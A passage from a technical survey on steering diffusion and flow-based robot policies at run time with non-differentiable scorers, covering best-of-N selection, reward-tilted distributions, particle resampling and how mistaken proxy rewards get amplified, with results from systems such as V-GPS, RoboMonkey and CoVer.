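# Steering generative robot policies at run time with non-differentiable rewards, and the exploitation of wrong rewards

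## Generative robot policies, rewards and what it means to steer them

A generative robot policy is a controller that samples its actions from a learned probability distribution. Given the current camera images, and usually a written instruction, it draws one of the movements that human demonstrations made likely, so two draws from the same input may differ. Engineers can use this variation to find higher-scoring actions without changing the network's weights, either by scoring several candidates or by pushing the sampling process toward high-scoring ones. Spending computation this way during deployment is called run-time search. The pretrained policy, before any steering or further training, is the base policy, and whatever rates the candidates is the scorer.

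### From noise to motor commands

The usual construction dates from 2023, when Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, carried diffusion, a technique from image generation, over to robot arms. Their policy produces an action chunk, a short sequence of commands generated together and executed before the policy runs again. In training, the procedure adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to a demonstrated chunk, and a network ε learns to predict that noise from the noisy chunk and the observation O. Generation works in the other direction. The chunk starts as pure noise, Aᴷ, and each of K steps computes

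Aᵏ⁻¹ = α (Aᵏ − γ ε(O, Aᵏ, k) + fresh noise),

where a fixed schedule sets α, γ and the amount of fresh noise. Every step removes part of the predicted noise, and the last result, A⁰, is the chunk that the robot executes. This is denoising.

For their real-robot experiments, Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels but generated actions with only 10, which took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia 3080 graphics card. In their real-robot version of Push-T, a task in which an arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the policy issued ten commands a second and the system interpolated them to 125 a second. The robot executes only the first part of each predicted chunk of actions. Executing more of the chunk makes the motion more consistent but slows the reaction to surprises. In their simulated tests, executing eight steps worked best for most tasks.

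Flow matching reaches the same end with a simpler rule. Take a demonstrated chunk a, draw noise z, and blend them as t·a + (1 − t)·z, with t running from 0 to 1. The velocity along that line is a − z, and a network v learns to predict it from the blend and the observation. To generate, start at noise and take small steps along the predicted velocity. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used this method in a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Ten steps of size 0.1 turn noise into 50 actions. (The training target printed in *π0* has the subtraction the other way round, which does not fit its own update rule. The sign given here follows Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*.)

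The timings matter for search. With three cameras and an RTX 4090 card, π0 needed 73 milliseconds per chunk, with 46 spent processing the images and the rest of the observation and 27 on the ten flow steps. Robots controlled at 20 Hz executed 16 actions before the next query, and those controlled at 50 Hz executed 25, so they needed a new chunk every 0.8 or 0.5 seconds respectively. Later models kept this scheme. The π0.6 model described in *π*0.6* (2025) still outputs joint angles and gripper commands at 50 Hz, but its action-generating network has grown from about 300 million to 860 million parameters. *RoboQuest* (2026) describes a simulated mobile robot whose policy also uses ten flow steps, here to generate a one-second chunk of 20 actions. Each action consists of 12 numbers for the arm, gripper, base and torso, so each candidate in a search is a point in a 240-dimensional space.

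Two developments change the time budget. *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) describes an asynchronous scheme in which the computer prepares the next chunk while the robot is still executing the current one. *DriftingVLA* (2026) generates a chunk in a single pass instead of repeated steps, which is faster but leaves no half-finished chunk for a steering method to modify.

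### Why one observation gives several actions

A diffusion policy draws random noise at the start and again at each step, while a flow policy usually draws it only at the start. For a given observation, a flow policy's starting noise then determines the action chunk, so choosing an action amounts to choosing a noise vector. Chi and colleagues illustrate the benefit of randomness with a Push-T state in which the arm can go round the block on the left or the right. Their diffusion policy learned both routes and kept to one within each attempt.

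Researchers disagree about how much real choice this randomness offers. Pan and colleagues sampled many actions from flow policies in simulated states they chose for their ambiguity, including Push-T with the arm on the block's axis of symmetry. They found a single cluster of actions each time, and in Push-T every trajectory went to the same side. The actions with the highest returns were spread evenly through the cluster. When they replaced the random sample with the average of 64 samples, success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task. If most policies are like that, search has much less to choose from than the left-or-right picture suggests.

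*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) froze a diffusion policy and trained a small selector to pick one of 24 fixed noise sequences for it. On a simulated drawer task, that choice alone changed how often the robot succeeded. The drawer policies began at 17 and 23 percent success, whereas Pan's already succeeded most of the time. A policy that fails often probably has more variation worth selecting from.

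### True reward and proxy reward

A reward is a number that rates what the robot did. Over an episode, meaning one attempt from start to success, failure or timeout, the rewards add up to the return:

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T.

Many manipulation tasks give a reward only at the end. *TraceFlow* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels each attempt only as a success or a failure. Black and colleagues graded their real-robot trials more finely. Egg packing, for example, is scored out of seven, with one point for each egg in its slot and one for closing the lid.

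A return is defined over a whole episode, but steering acts on one chunk of actions at a time. A scorer that rates a single chunk therefore has to estimate the return that will follow from it, as a value function does. Even a perfect estimate improves the policy only locally, at the current observation. *Timestep Weighting* (2026) points out that this local improvement is separate from the question of which observations the robot encounters, and that better actions now will change which ones it encounters later.

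The true reward measures the outcome that people want. The proxy reward is the score that the method actually optimizes. In the simulated drawer task of Luo and colleagues, the instruction is to open the middle drawer, and the true reward comes from the simulator's own record of the drawer's position: at least 54 millimetres counts as open. The proxy is Robometer, a learned model that receives eight camera frames and returns a probability of success. In one of their examples Robometer scored an attempt that opened the upper drawer as highly as one that opened the middle drawer. Ordinary drawers do not report their position, so outside simulation something like Robometer is often all there is. (Strictly, the 54 millimetres are a stand-in as well, for what a person would call an open drawer, though a much closer one.)

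### Why the gradient is often missing

When the reward is a smooth function of the action, its gradient can be used to steer the policy. *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (Chen, Ruan and Kingston, 2026) gives the standard form, which subtracts w times the gradient of a cost with respect to the partly denoised chunk after each denoising step. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each number in the chunk. A non-differentiable reward can be computed but has no usable gradient of this kind. Such rewards are common in manipulation.

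Binary success is the simplest non-differentiable reward. A drawer open by 30 millimetres scores 0, and so does one open by 31. The reward's derivative is zero everywhere except at the success threshold, where it does not exist.

Contact causes the same problem in the physics. While the gripper isn't touching a cup, a small change in the gripper's path doesn't move the cup. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that a reward that depends only on the cup then gives no signal to touch it. Once contact begins, the motion can change abruptly.

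Some simulators compute derivatives, while others, like the real world, provide none. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) found that using simulator derivatives can make learning worse where the physics is stiff, chaotic or nearly discontinuous. The resulting bias may not show up in the variance of the estimates, so an engineer may not notice it. According to *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025), most methods that train in simulation for use on real robots still avoid simulator gradients. The paper's own method, also covered in the contact tutorial, keeps hard contact in the simulation and softens it only when computing derivatives. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) still lists bias and instability under contact among the open challenges.

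Rewards from a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text together, are also non-differentiable for the purpose of steering. The network is differentiable with respect to pixels, but steering needs the derivative with respect to motor commands, which would require differentiating through the robot, the objects and the camera as well. When the model's output is a word or a grade from 1 to 5, that output is discrete, so the final step isn't differentiable either.

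When a reward has no gradient, engineers can train a smooth network to predict the score from the action and use that network's gradient instead. The network only approximates the reward, which is itself a proxy for the intended behavior. *JevVLA* (2026) steers with a differentiable scorer and notes that sampling-based methods can optimize cost functions that have no gradient.

### The reward-tilted distribution

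With a scorer in hand, the tempting instruction is to find the action with the highest score, wherever it lies. Most points in a 240-dimensional space of commands are useless jerks, however, and a scorer fitted to ordinary motion has no reliable rating for them. The usual compromise rewards a high score and charges for distance from the base policy. Write p₀ for the base policy's distribution over actions, and look for the distribution q that maximizes

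E_q[r(a)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀).

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the KL divergence, the average under q of ln(q(a)/p₀(a)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows, in units called nats, as q moves away. The constant β is the price of one nat. The solution is the reward-tilted distribution:

p(a) = p₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one.

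*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026), a work from outside robotics, gives the two-line proof. Solving the formula for r(a) and substituting the result into the objective gives β ln Z − β · KL(q ‖ p). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when q equals p. The same argument holds for the starting noise if each noise vector receives the reward of the output it produces, which is why some methods search over noise instead of actions.

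Under a binary reward alone, every distribution that always succeeds is equally good. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that adding the KL penalty for distance from the base policy leaves exactly one maximizer. This maximizer multiplies the probability of every successful action by the same factor, so their relative odds stay the same as in the base policy.

Take two actions. The base policy chooses the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, and the rewards are 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the first keeps its weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the second gets 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.739. Dividing by the sum, 1.639, gives the second action a probability of 0.45. Other values of β give the following:

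| β | Probability of the second action | KL divergence from the base policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, choosing the second action every time gives a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15, for a total of −0.15. The unchanged base policy does better, with a total of 0.10, and the tilted distribution reaches 0.25.

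The pattern in the table holds in general: as β falls, the expected reward never decreases, and *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the divergence never decreases either. (That paper, like several others, multiplies the reward by β where the formula here divides by it, so its β rises as this one falls.) *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) adds that when the base policy's average reward is below a required level, the tilted distribution that just reaches that level has the smallest divergence of any distribution that meets the requirement. An action to which the base policy gives probability zero keeps probability zero at any β, so tilting only changes the relative probabilities of actions the policy might already take.

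### Two routes to the same target

Run-time search approximates the tilted distribution anew at each query, without changing the weights. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N candidates and executes the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial with examples mainly from images and proteins, treats a family of such methods as approximations to the same tilted distribution.

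Training, usually by reinforcement learning, changes the weights until ordinary samples come from near the target distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that maximizing the objective over all the distributions a network can represent is the same as finding the one with the smallest divergence from the tilted distribution. Training does this computation before deployment, whereas search has to compute at every action chunk. However, *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training methods typically need extensive tuning of the balance between reward and closeness to the demonstrated behaviour, which a run-time method can adjust without retraining.

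Uehara and colleagues see another advantage in applying the reward directly, because training first converts feedback into data and may lose information in the process. They say this matters most when the feedback is highly accurate. In manipulation, it often is not. The derivation above holds even if r is not the true reward. Suppose the second action in the worked case opens the wrong drawer and the scorer mistakenly gives it 1. By the same arithmetic, a robot that made this error one time in ten now makes it nearly one time in two. Search and training would both aim for that distribution. Search applies the scorer's mistake to each new chunk until someone switches it off, while training stores the mistake in the weights. Experiments are needed to show how far each method follows a wrong reward and whether anyone would notice in time.

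## Sampling several actions and executing the best-scored one

The simplest run-time search needs a policy whose samples differ and a scorer that can rank them. One pass of the loop goes like this:

1. Read the camera images and the instruction.
2. Draw N candidate action chunks from the base policy.
3. Score each candidate.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest score, or draw one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/β).
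5. Execute all or part of the chosen chunk, then return to step 1.

The scorer only has to return a number, so the reward doesn't need a gradient. The method also works without access to the policy's weights, so it can be used on a policy that a company offers only through a web interface.

Taking the maximum in step 4 is best-of-N. The random version is a softmax with parameter β. As N grows, softmax selection approaches the reward-tilted distribution with the same β. As β shrinks toward zero, softmax selection becomes best-of-N.

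### What N candidates buy, and how far they move the policy

Suppose each candidate succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and the scorer always scores successes above failures. The chance that at least one of N candidates succeeds is 1 − 0.8ᴺ, which is 67 percent for five candidates and 89 percent for ten. The experiments below show that neither independence nor perfect scoring holds very well on real robots.

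Selection also changes the distribution of executed actions, and the size of the change has a simple formula. Give each action a rank u, the share of the base policy's actions that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹, so best-of-N multiplies the base policy's probability of an action by exactly that factor. The KL divergence is the average of ln N + (N − 1)·ln u under the new density. The average of ln u there is −1/N, which gives

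KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The formula gives 1.40 nats for N = 10 and 3.62 for N = 100, so ten times the computation adds only about 2.2 nats. The derivation assumes no two candidates tie. Ties make the divergence smaller, so in general the formula is an upper bound. For example, with the success-or-failure scorer above and N = 10, the divergence is 1.12 nats rather than 1.40.

The bound covers one selection, so an episode with 30 selections can accumulate 30 times as much, or 42 nats at N = 10. The bound also holds only if the candidates come from the base policy, which isn't true of several systems described below.

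### V-GPS on a real arm

An early demonstration on a real robot is Value-Guided Policy Steering (V-GPS), which *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) applied to Octo-small-1.5, a small open-source diffusion policy. At each time step, V-GPS draws K actions from the policy, scores each with a value function trained on recorded demonstrations, and selects one by the softmax rule. On the real robot, the team set K to 50 and always chose the highest-scoring action.

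The team tested a WidowX, a small six-joint robot arm, on six tasks with 20 attempts each. Mean success rose from 0.24 to 0.44, or from 29 to 53 successes in 120 attempts. The paper's headline figure of 82 percent is the relative gain. Gains varied widely by task. Success at putting a mushroom on a cloth rose from 0.35 to 0.70, while success at putting a sweet potato on a cloth rose from 0.30 to 0.35, a single extra success.

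The mushroom task shows that selection works well when the policy can already produce the right action but does so too rarely. Octo could grasp the mushroom but tended to drop it before the arm reached the cloth. Some of the 50 sampled actions evidently kept the gripper closed, and the value function ranked these higher until the arm was over the cloth.

A control experiment in simulation separates the contributions of the policy and the scorer. The task was to put an eggplant in a basket. A related policy, Octo-small, succeeded 49 percent of the time, both on its own and when one of its samples was chosen at random. Choosing the sample with the value function raised the success rate to 84 percent. When the same value function ranked actions from a random policy, the robot never succeeded.

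The gains were smaller in simulation. The average over six tasks rose for all five policies, but only from 0.17 to 0.18 for Octo-base and from 0.24 to 0.27 for OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA. Nakamoto and colleagues also tried several values of K and β in simulation and reported the best result for each policy, which somewhat overstates the method's gains.

A later test was less favourable. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) paired V-GPS with OpenVLA on a real WidowX, in four tasks chosen for unfamiliar objects or instructions. The combination succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, against 14 for OpenVLA alone. They sampled 10 candidates and chose among them with a softmax (β = 1), instead of sampling 50 and taking the maximum, so this isn't a clean replication. But Nakamoto's team had warned that its value function, trained on data from only two kinds of robot, would have limited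 use with new objects and instructions.

### Perfect scorers and real ones

Much of the enthusiasm for sampling rests on experiments with an oracle, a scorer that has access to the right answer. RoboMonkey, the system that Kwok's team built, began with one. The team took 1,000 situations from a dataset of recorded demonstrations, generated 10,000 candidate actions for each, and let the oracle choose the candidate closest to what the human operator had done. OpenVLA's action error fell by 59.3 percent. Across several policies, the error e followed an approximate power law in the number of samples k,

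log e ≈ log a + b · log k,

with b negative, so each doubling of k cuts the error by about the same fraction.

In the same experiment, however, actions drawn uniformly at random also beat a single OpenVLA action once the oracle had more than 100 to choose from. Random sampling uses no information about the task, so the improvement in that case comes entirely from the oracle. The curves show that the samples include good actions, but not whether a robot can find them without the oracle.

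With a learned scorer the gain shrinks. Given 64 candidates, RoboMonkey's own scorer reduced the action error by 21 percent, and the V-GPS value function reduced it by 6 percent. (Part of the gap to 59.3 percent is simply the smaller number of candidates.)

Action error is also an imperfect measure of task success. The human's action may be only one of several good ones, and a robot that goes around an obstacle on the other side has a large error but may still finish the task. RoboMonkey's scorer was trained on 20 million pairs of actions in which the one closer to the human's was labeled better, so it may give good alternatives lower scores.

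In deployment, RoboMonkey draws five actions from OpenVLA and decides by majority vote whether the gripper opens or closes. It then fits a Gaussian distribution to the six numbers describing the arm's motion, draws 16 new candidates from it, and executes the one that a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model scores highest. This takes less compute than 16 full runs of the policy, but the candidates no longer come from the base policy, so the KL bound limits the distance from the fitted Gaussian and not from OpenVLA. If the five samples split between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right, the Gaussian's centre lies in between, at the obstacle. When the samples form a single cluster, as Pan and colleagues found in their simulated tasks, the fit does little harm.

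On the real WidowX tasks, RoboMonkey succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts and OpenVLA in 14. In SIMPLER, a simulated benchmark built to track real performance, RoboMonkey averaged 47.5 percent over four tasks, 9 points above OpenVLA, again with the best settings reported for each task. After the team adapted both the policy and the scorer to the LIBERO benchmark, RoboMonkey raised success on ten long simulated tasks from 49.8 to 56.5 percent, with no improvement on two of them.

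### Other ways to score a candidate

*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a much smaller scorer, with 0.2 billion parameters. For each candidate action, the network outputs a score and a direction in which to move the action. The system samples extra candidates along that direction, scores them too, and executes the best one. The network learned to predict the direction from demonstrations, so the method doesn't need to differentiate a reward. However, the extra candidates, like RoboMonkey's, may be actions that the base policy would hardly ever produce.

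Dai and colleagues tested RoVer with three policies on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot attempts five tasks in a row and is scored on how many it completes before failing. With the best setting tried for each policy, the average rose from 3.19 to 3.33 for the weakest, from 3.61 to 3.84 for the next, and from 4.01 to 4.12 for the best. The best policy generates chunks of actions, and RoVer scored only the first action of each chunk, which the researchers give as the reason more candidates didn't reliably help that policy. On a real robot with a diffusion policy as the base, success rose from 51 to 62 out of 70 attempts. Most of the gain came from attempts with objects in unfamiliar positions.

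*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents MG-Select, which scores candidate actions with the policy's own token probabilities instead of an external scorer. The base policy is π0-FAST, a VLA that outputs actions as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model outputs words. For each token, MG-Select computes the policy's probability distribution over possible values twice, once normally and once with the instruction or the robot's joint readings hidden, and measures the KL divergence between the two. It executes the candidate with the largest divergence over the first few tokens. The idea is that the policy is confident about an action that depends strongly on the hidden information.

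The headline result is a 168 percent relative gain on simulated kitchen pick-and-place tasks, from 5.3 to 14.2 percent success. Most of that is not selection. The team also retrained the policy with some inputs randomly hidden, and without this extra training, selection raised success only from 5.3 to 7.2 percent. With more demonstrations the breakdown is clearer:

| Simulated pick-and-place, 100 demonstrations per task | Success (%) |
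|---|---|
| Original policy | 17.0 |
| Original policy with MG-Select | 22.6 |
| Retrained policy | 28.5 |
| Retrained policy, choosing the most probable of 4 samples | 30.5 |
| Retrained policy with MG-Select, 4 samples | 31.0 |

On the retrained policy, choosing actions by the new score does half a point better than taking the most probable candidate. Over all 24 kitchen tasks, the advantage is 1.3 points. The score cannot detect when a policy is confident but wrong. But it takes little computation, and on two real tasks with unfamiliar objects, without the retraining, Jang and colleagues report 23 successes in 32 attempts, compared with 17.

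*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, June 2026) describes another approach, VERITAS. At the start of an episode, a vision-language model looks at the first camera image and the instruction and names the object to focus on, and a detection model locates it. The vision-language model then draws a trace, a series of points across the image that the gripper should follow. From then on, the system scores actions geometrically. It samples five action chunks, projects the gripper's path under each one into the image, and executes the chunk whose path lies closest to the trace.

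Success improved by an average of 12.6 percent in simulation and 35 percent on real robots, where the team tested each of two policies on two tasks with 50 attempts per task. These figures are probably percentage points, which the paper writes as percent elsewhere. The trace stays fixed during the episode, so if an object rolls away, the robot follows an outdated line. A flat image also lacks depth information, so two quite different motions can project onto the same path.

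Zhang and Shah found the largest gain in simulation on block stacking, the hardest of their four tasks. They suggest that the policy's sampled actions vary more when the policy is uncertain, which gives the scorer a wider choice. Luo and colleagues' drawer policies, which also started from low success rates, fit the same pattern.

Four of the systems have real-robot results that allow a count of successes:

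| System | Base policy | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-GPS (Nakamoto and colleagues) | Octo-small-1.5 | 29 of 120 | 53 of 120 |
| RoboMonkey (Kwok and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 14 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| RoVer (Dai and colleagues) | Diffusion Policy | 51 of 70 | 62 of 70 |
| MG-Select, unfamiliar objects (Jang and colleagues) | π0-FAST-DROID | 17 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the robots, tasks and policies differ. The last difference, six attempts out of 32, could easily be due to chance. Still, all four differences are in the same direction, and none of the four results relied on an oracle.

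### Rephrasing the instruction

In most of these systems, the candidates differ only by random noise. CoVer, introduced in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also varies the instruction, because VLAs often act differently when the same request is reworded. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model uses an image of the scene to write eight versions of the instruction. At each decision, the policy generates five action chunks per version, 40 in all, and a scorer rates how well each chunk fits the user's original instruction. CoVer picks the version with the highest average score, then the best chunk within it. Averaging gives some protection against scoring errors, because one overrated chunk raises its version's average by only a fifth of the error.

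In an oracle test like RoboMonkey's, rephrasing the instruction reduced the action error more than sampling repeatedly from one instruction did, and doing both reduced it most. This shows only that the candidates included better actions.

The team measured task success with the real scorer in SIMPLER, using instructions it had deliberately worded to cause failures. π0 alone succeeded in 41.5 percent of attempts on familiar tasks and 29.7 percent on unfamiliar ones with extra objects in view. Adding CoVer raised these rates by about 16 and 31 percentage points. Picking one rephrasing at random, with no scorer, left the averages almost unchanged at 42.3 and 28.7 percent, so the gains came from the scorer.

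The paper's title compares verification with training. Fine-tuning π0 on rephrased instructions brought familiar tasks to 44 percent. The abstract reports that verification beats this by 22 points, but that figure matches the 65.5 percent reached by a system that used both the fine-tuning and CoVer. For CoVer without the fine-tuning, the text gives a lead of 15 points. That is still a large gain, but the instructions were chosen to be difficult, and the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary requests.

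CoVer raised the average success of a newer policy, π0.5, from 3.8 to 13.1 percent on three simulated tasks from the PolaRiS benchmark. Nearly all of the gain came from one task, cleaning a pan. Success at block stacking rose from zero to 0.7 percent. On a real WidowX robot arm, CoVer beat the fine-tuned policy by 30 percentage points on one task and 60 on the other.

RoboMonkey was a baseline in the SIMPLER tests, where its scorer failed to pick good actions under the difficult instructions. V-GPS had fared similarly in RoboMonkey's own tests a year earlier. Each team tests its rivals on the problem its own method was designed for, but the repeated result still suggests that a scorer that works in one setting can't be assumed to work in another.

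### The cost in time

While a robot samples and scores actions, it must either wait or keep acting on an old decision. How much this matters depends mostly on the size of the policy. With the small Octo model, Nakamoto and colleagues measured 75 milliseconds for one action and 120 for the best of 50, both within the 200 milliseconds between their robot's commands. RoboMonkey takes about 650 milliseconds to sample and check 16 candidates on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre card, which limits it to 1.5 decisions a second. Scoring takes up a bit more than half of that time.

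Part of CoVer's scorer runs in parallel with the policy, and the rest adds only 8 milliseconds. The policy is the bottleneck. On an RTX 5090, π0.5 takes 56 milliseconds to generate one chunk, 445 for 16 and 865 for 32. At that rate, the 40 candidates used in CoVer's experiments would take about 1.1 seconds. A π0 robot controlled at 20 Hz needs a new chunk every 0.8 seconds, so it would have time for 16 candidates but not 40.

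All candidates for one decision start from the same images, so the system can save some of this time by processing the images once and reusing the result. In RoVer, this cut the time for ten candidates from 414 to 93 milliseconds on an older V100 GPU. A similar method reduced MG-Select's latency by 45 percent with four candidates. VERITAS does its slow reasoning before the robot moves, and each geometric check then takes less than a millisecond. With five candidates, its robot kept running at 15 commands a second.

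Long chunks help too, since one search then covers more motion, at the price of slower reactions.

### Mistakes that all the candidates share

The 67 and 89 percent figures rest on the assumption that candidates fail independently. A policy that succeeded 40 percent of the time in half of all scenes and never in the other half would still average 20 percent. However, five candidates would include a success in only 46 percent of cases, and ten in just under 50 percent. More candidates could not raise this above 50 percent, because in the other half of scenes every sample has the same fault and even a perfect scorer has no successful candidate to choose.

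Jang and colleagues observe that VLAs fine-tuned on a task often memorize the demonstrated motions, so repeated samples come out nearly identical. In their simulated kitchen, pick-and-place success rose from 27.6 percent with one sample to 31.0 percent with four, but reaching 33.3 percent took 64. In Zhang and Shah's simulated tests, the benefit levelled off beyond eight samples. They note that their scorer can only choose among the actions the policy proposes. Their real-robot tests also included PIVOT, a rival system that chooses among simple predefined movements instead of a trained policy's samples. PIVOT never completed a task, which Zhang and Shah attribute to its poor proposals, although it also selects actions in a different way.

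Another weakness of plain best-of-N is that it executes the highest-scored action even when every sampled action is wrong.

Raising the noise mainly produces variations on the same motion. This can fix a grasp that is a centimetre off, but it is much less likely to redirect an arm heading for the wrong object. That error comes from the policy's interpretation of the scene and the instruction, which all the samples share.

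Rephrasing the instruction does address that kind of error. In the real-robot tests of CoVer, the base π0 often failed to start moving and never succeeded. More samples from the same instruction would mostly have left the arm still, whereas a different wording could get it moving. But rephrasing can also make the policy perform worse. With one random rephrasing and no scorer, the simulated robot put the eggplant in the basket 78 percent of the time but got a Red Bull can onto a plate only 1 percent of the time. One model also generates all eight versions of the instruction from one image, so if it misidentifies the can, all 40 candidates may inherit the error.

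## Steering inside the denoising process without reward gradients

Best-of-N fully denoises every candidate before scoring any of them. A method that scores partially denoised candidates can drop poor ones early or push them toward higher reward. Pushing usually relies on the reward's gradient, but dropping poor candidates and copying good ones requires only the scores.

### Guidance with a gradient

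Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, change the policy's noise prediction ε(O, Aᵏ, k) before each denoising step:

ε̂ = ε(O, Aᵏ, k) − s · √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ∇d(Aᵏ).

Here d is the score, ∇d is its gradient, and s sets the steering strength. The noise schedule fixes ᾱₖ, which is near 0 for pure noise and near 1 for an almost finished chunk. Denoising subtracts the predicted noise, so subtracting the gradient from that prediction moves the chunk toward a higher d.

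The score comes from a learned model that uses the current camera image and an action chunk to predict how the scene will look much later. Du and Song compare the prediction with images of outcomes they want and, optionally, of outcomes they want to avoid. They compare features from a pretrained image network, so every step from action to score is a neural network or a distance, and the score has a gradient with respect to the action. Guidance runs the model on noisy chunks, so they also added noise to the actions in its training data.

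Du and Song also used the same score d to rank finished samples from the base policy, which separates the effect of guidance from that of the scorer. They ran the tests on CALVIN's simulated desk, which has drawers, switches and coloured cubes. On the drawers and switches, guidance produced the requested behaviour 70 percent of the time on average, 8.7 times the base policy's rate. On the cubes, which start in random places, every steering method did worse, and ranking did no better than the base policy alone. In another test, they trained the base policy with only 1 percent of the demonstrations of turning on a switch. Guidance still reached 40 percent success, and ranking did consistently worse when such demonstrations were scarce. Ranking can select the rare action only if the policy samples it, while guidance can move a common action toward it.

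On a real arm, Du and Song steered a publicly available policy that places a cup on a saucer. Offered two cups, the robot took the one with the requested colour in 72.5 percent of attempts. It reached a red cup hidden behind a grey one 80 percent of the time. Guidance also doubled how often the arm touched a computer mouse, an object the base policy had never been trained to handle. This shows that guidance can take a robot outside the behaviour it learned, which is useful when the score is right. A large s produces jerky or incoherent motion, so they repeat each denoising step several times to limit this.

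Only the ∇d term steers the robot. With a binary reward or a vision-language model's grade, that term drops out, and the robot runs its base policy no matter how large s is.

Even when a reward has a gradient, following it can lead to a peak that isn't the highest. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) includes a simulated task in which a robot arm chooses where to stack blocks. The reward has a wide, low peak at one place and a narrow, high peak at another. From most starting points, the gradient leads to the low peak, and planners that simply followed it tended to stack the blocks there.

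### Copying the promising candidates

Particle resampling replaces the push with selection. A particle is one partly denoised action chunk, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. Start N particles from independent noise and denoise them all by a step.
2. Estimate the finished chunk that each particle is heading for.
3. Score each estimate and give the particle the weight exp(score/β).
4. Draw N particles with replacement, with probability proportional to weight.
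5. Continue denoising the survivors, and repeat from step 2 until the chunks are clean.
6. Execute the chunk with the highest score, or one drawn at random.

Statisticians call this sequential Monte Carlo. Researchers working on generative models also call it Feynman-Kac steering, after the formula for how a weighted population of random paths evolves.

The estimate in step 2 costs little, because it reuses an output that the policy has to compute anyway. For a diffusion policy it is

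Â⁰ = (Aᵏ − √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε) / √ᾱₖ,

which removes all the predicted noise at once. A flow policy at time t has the chunk Aₜ and the velocity v, and the estimate is Aₜ + (1 − t)·v. The extra work lies mostly in denoising N chunks and scoring them.

Take four particles whose estimated rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with β = 1:

| Particle | Reward | Weight | Probability in each draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
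| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.33 |
| C | 1 | 2.72 | 0.225 | 0.90 |
| D | 2 | 7.39 | 0.610 | 2.44 |

The numbers of copies are averages over many resamplings. In a single resampling, A and B each disappear with probability 0.71, and D takes all four places with probability 0.14. The copies of D start out identical and separate only if the next denoising steps add fresh noise. Diffusion samplers often add this noise, but flow samplers usually don't.

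Implementations differ in how they turn weights into copies. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) rounds the expected number of copies, which here gives none of A or B, one of C and two of D, so only three particles continue. Another common rule is to resample only when the effective sample size, 1/Σp², falls below a threshold such as N/2, where p are the probabilities in the table. Here the effective sample size is 2.29, meaning that the four weighted particles carry about as much information as 2.29 equally weighted ones. Since this is above N/2 = 2, the controller would keep all four and carry their weights forward.

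Multiplying each particle's weight by exp(r/β) at every denoising step counts the reward repeatedly. If the reward estimates stay the same for ten steps, the effect is the same as dividing β by ten. The correction is to weight each step by the change in the estimate, exp((r_new − r_old)/β), with r_old set to 0 at the start. The product over all steps is then exp(r_final/β), and a large enough population of particles approaches the reward-tilted distribution. Some systems omit this correction and can still work well, but their target distribution is different and usually greedier.

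### Searching the next step, the noise or the tree

Soft value-based decoding works on one candidate at a time. From the same noisy chunk it proposes several versions of the next one, each with different fresh noise. It scores the proposals, keeps one with probability proportional to exp(V/β), and throws away the rest. The score V is the soft value,

V(Aᵏ) = β · ln E[exp(r(A⁰)/β)],

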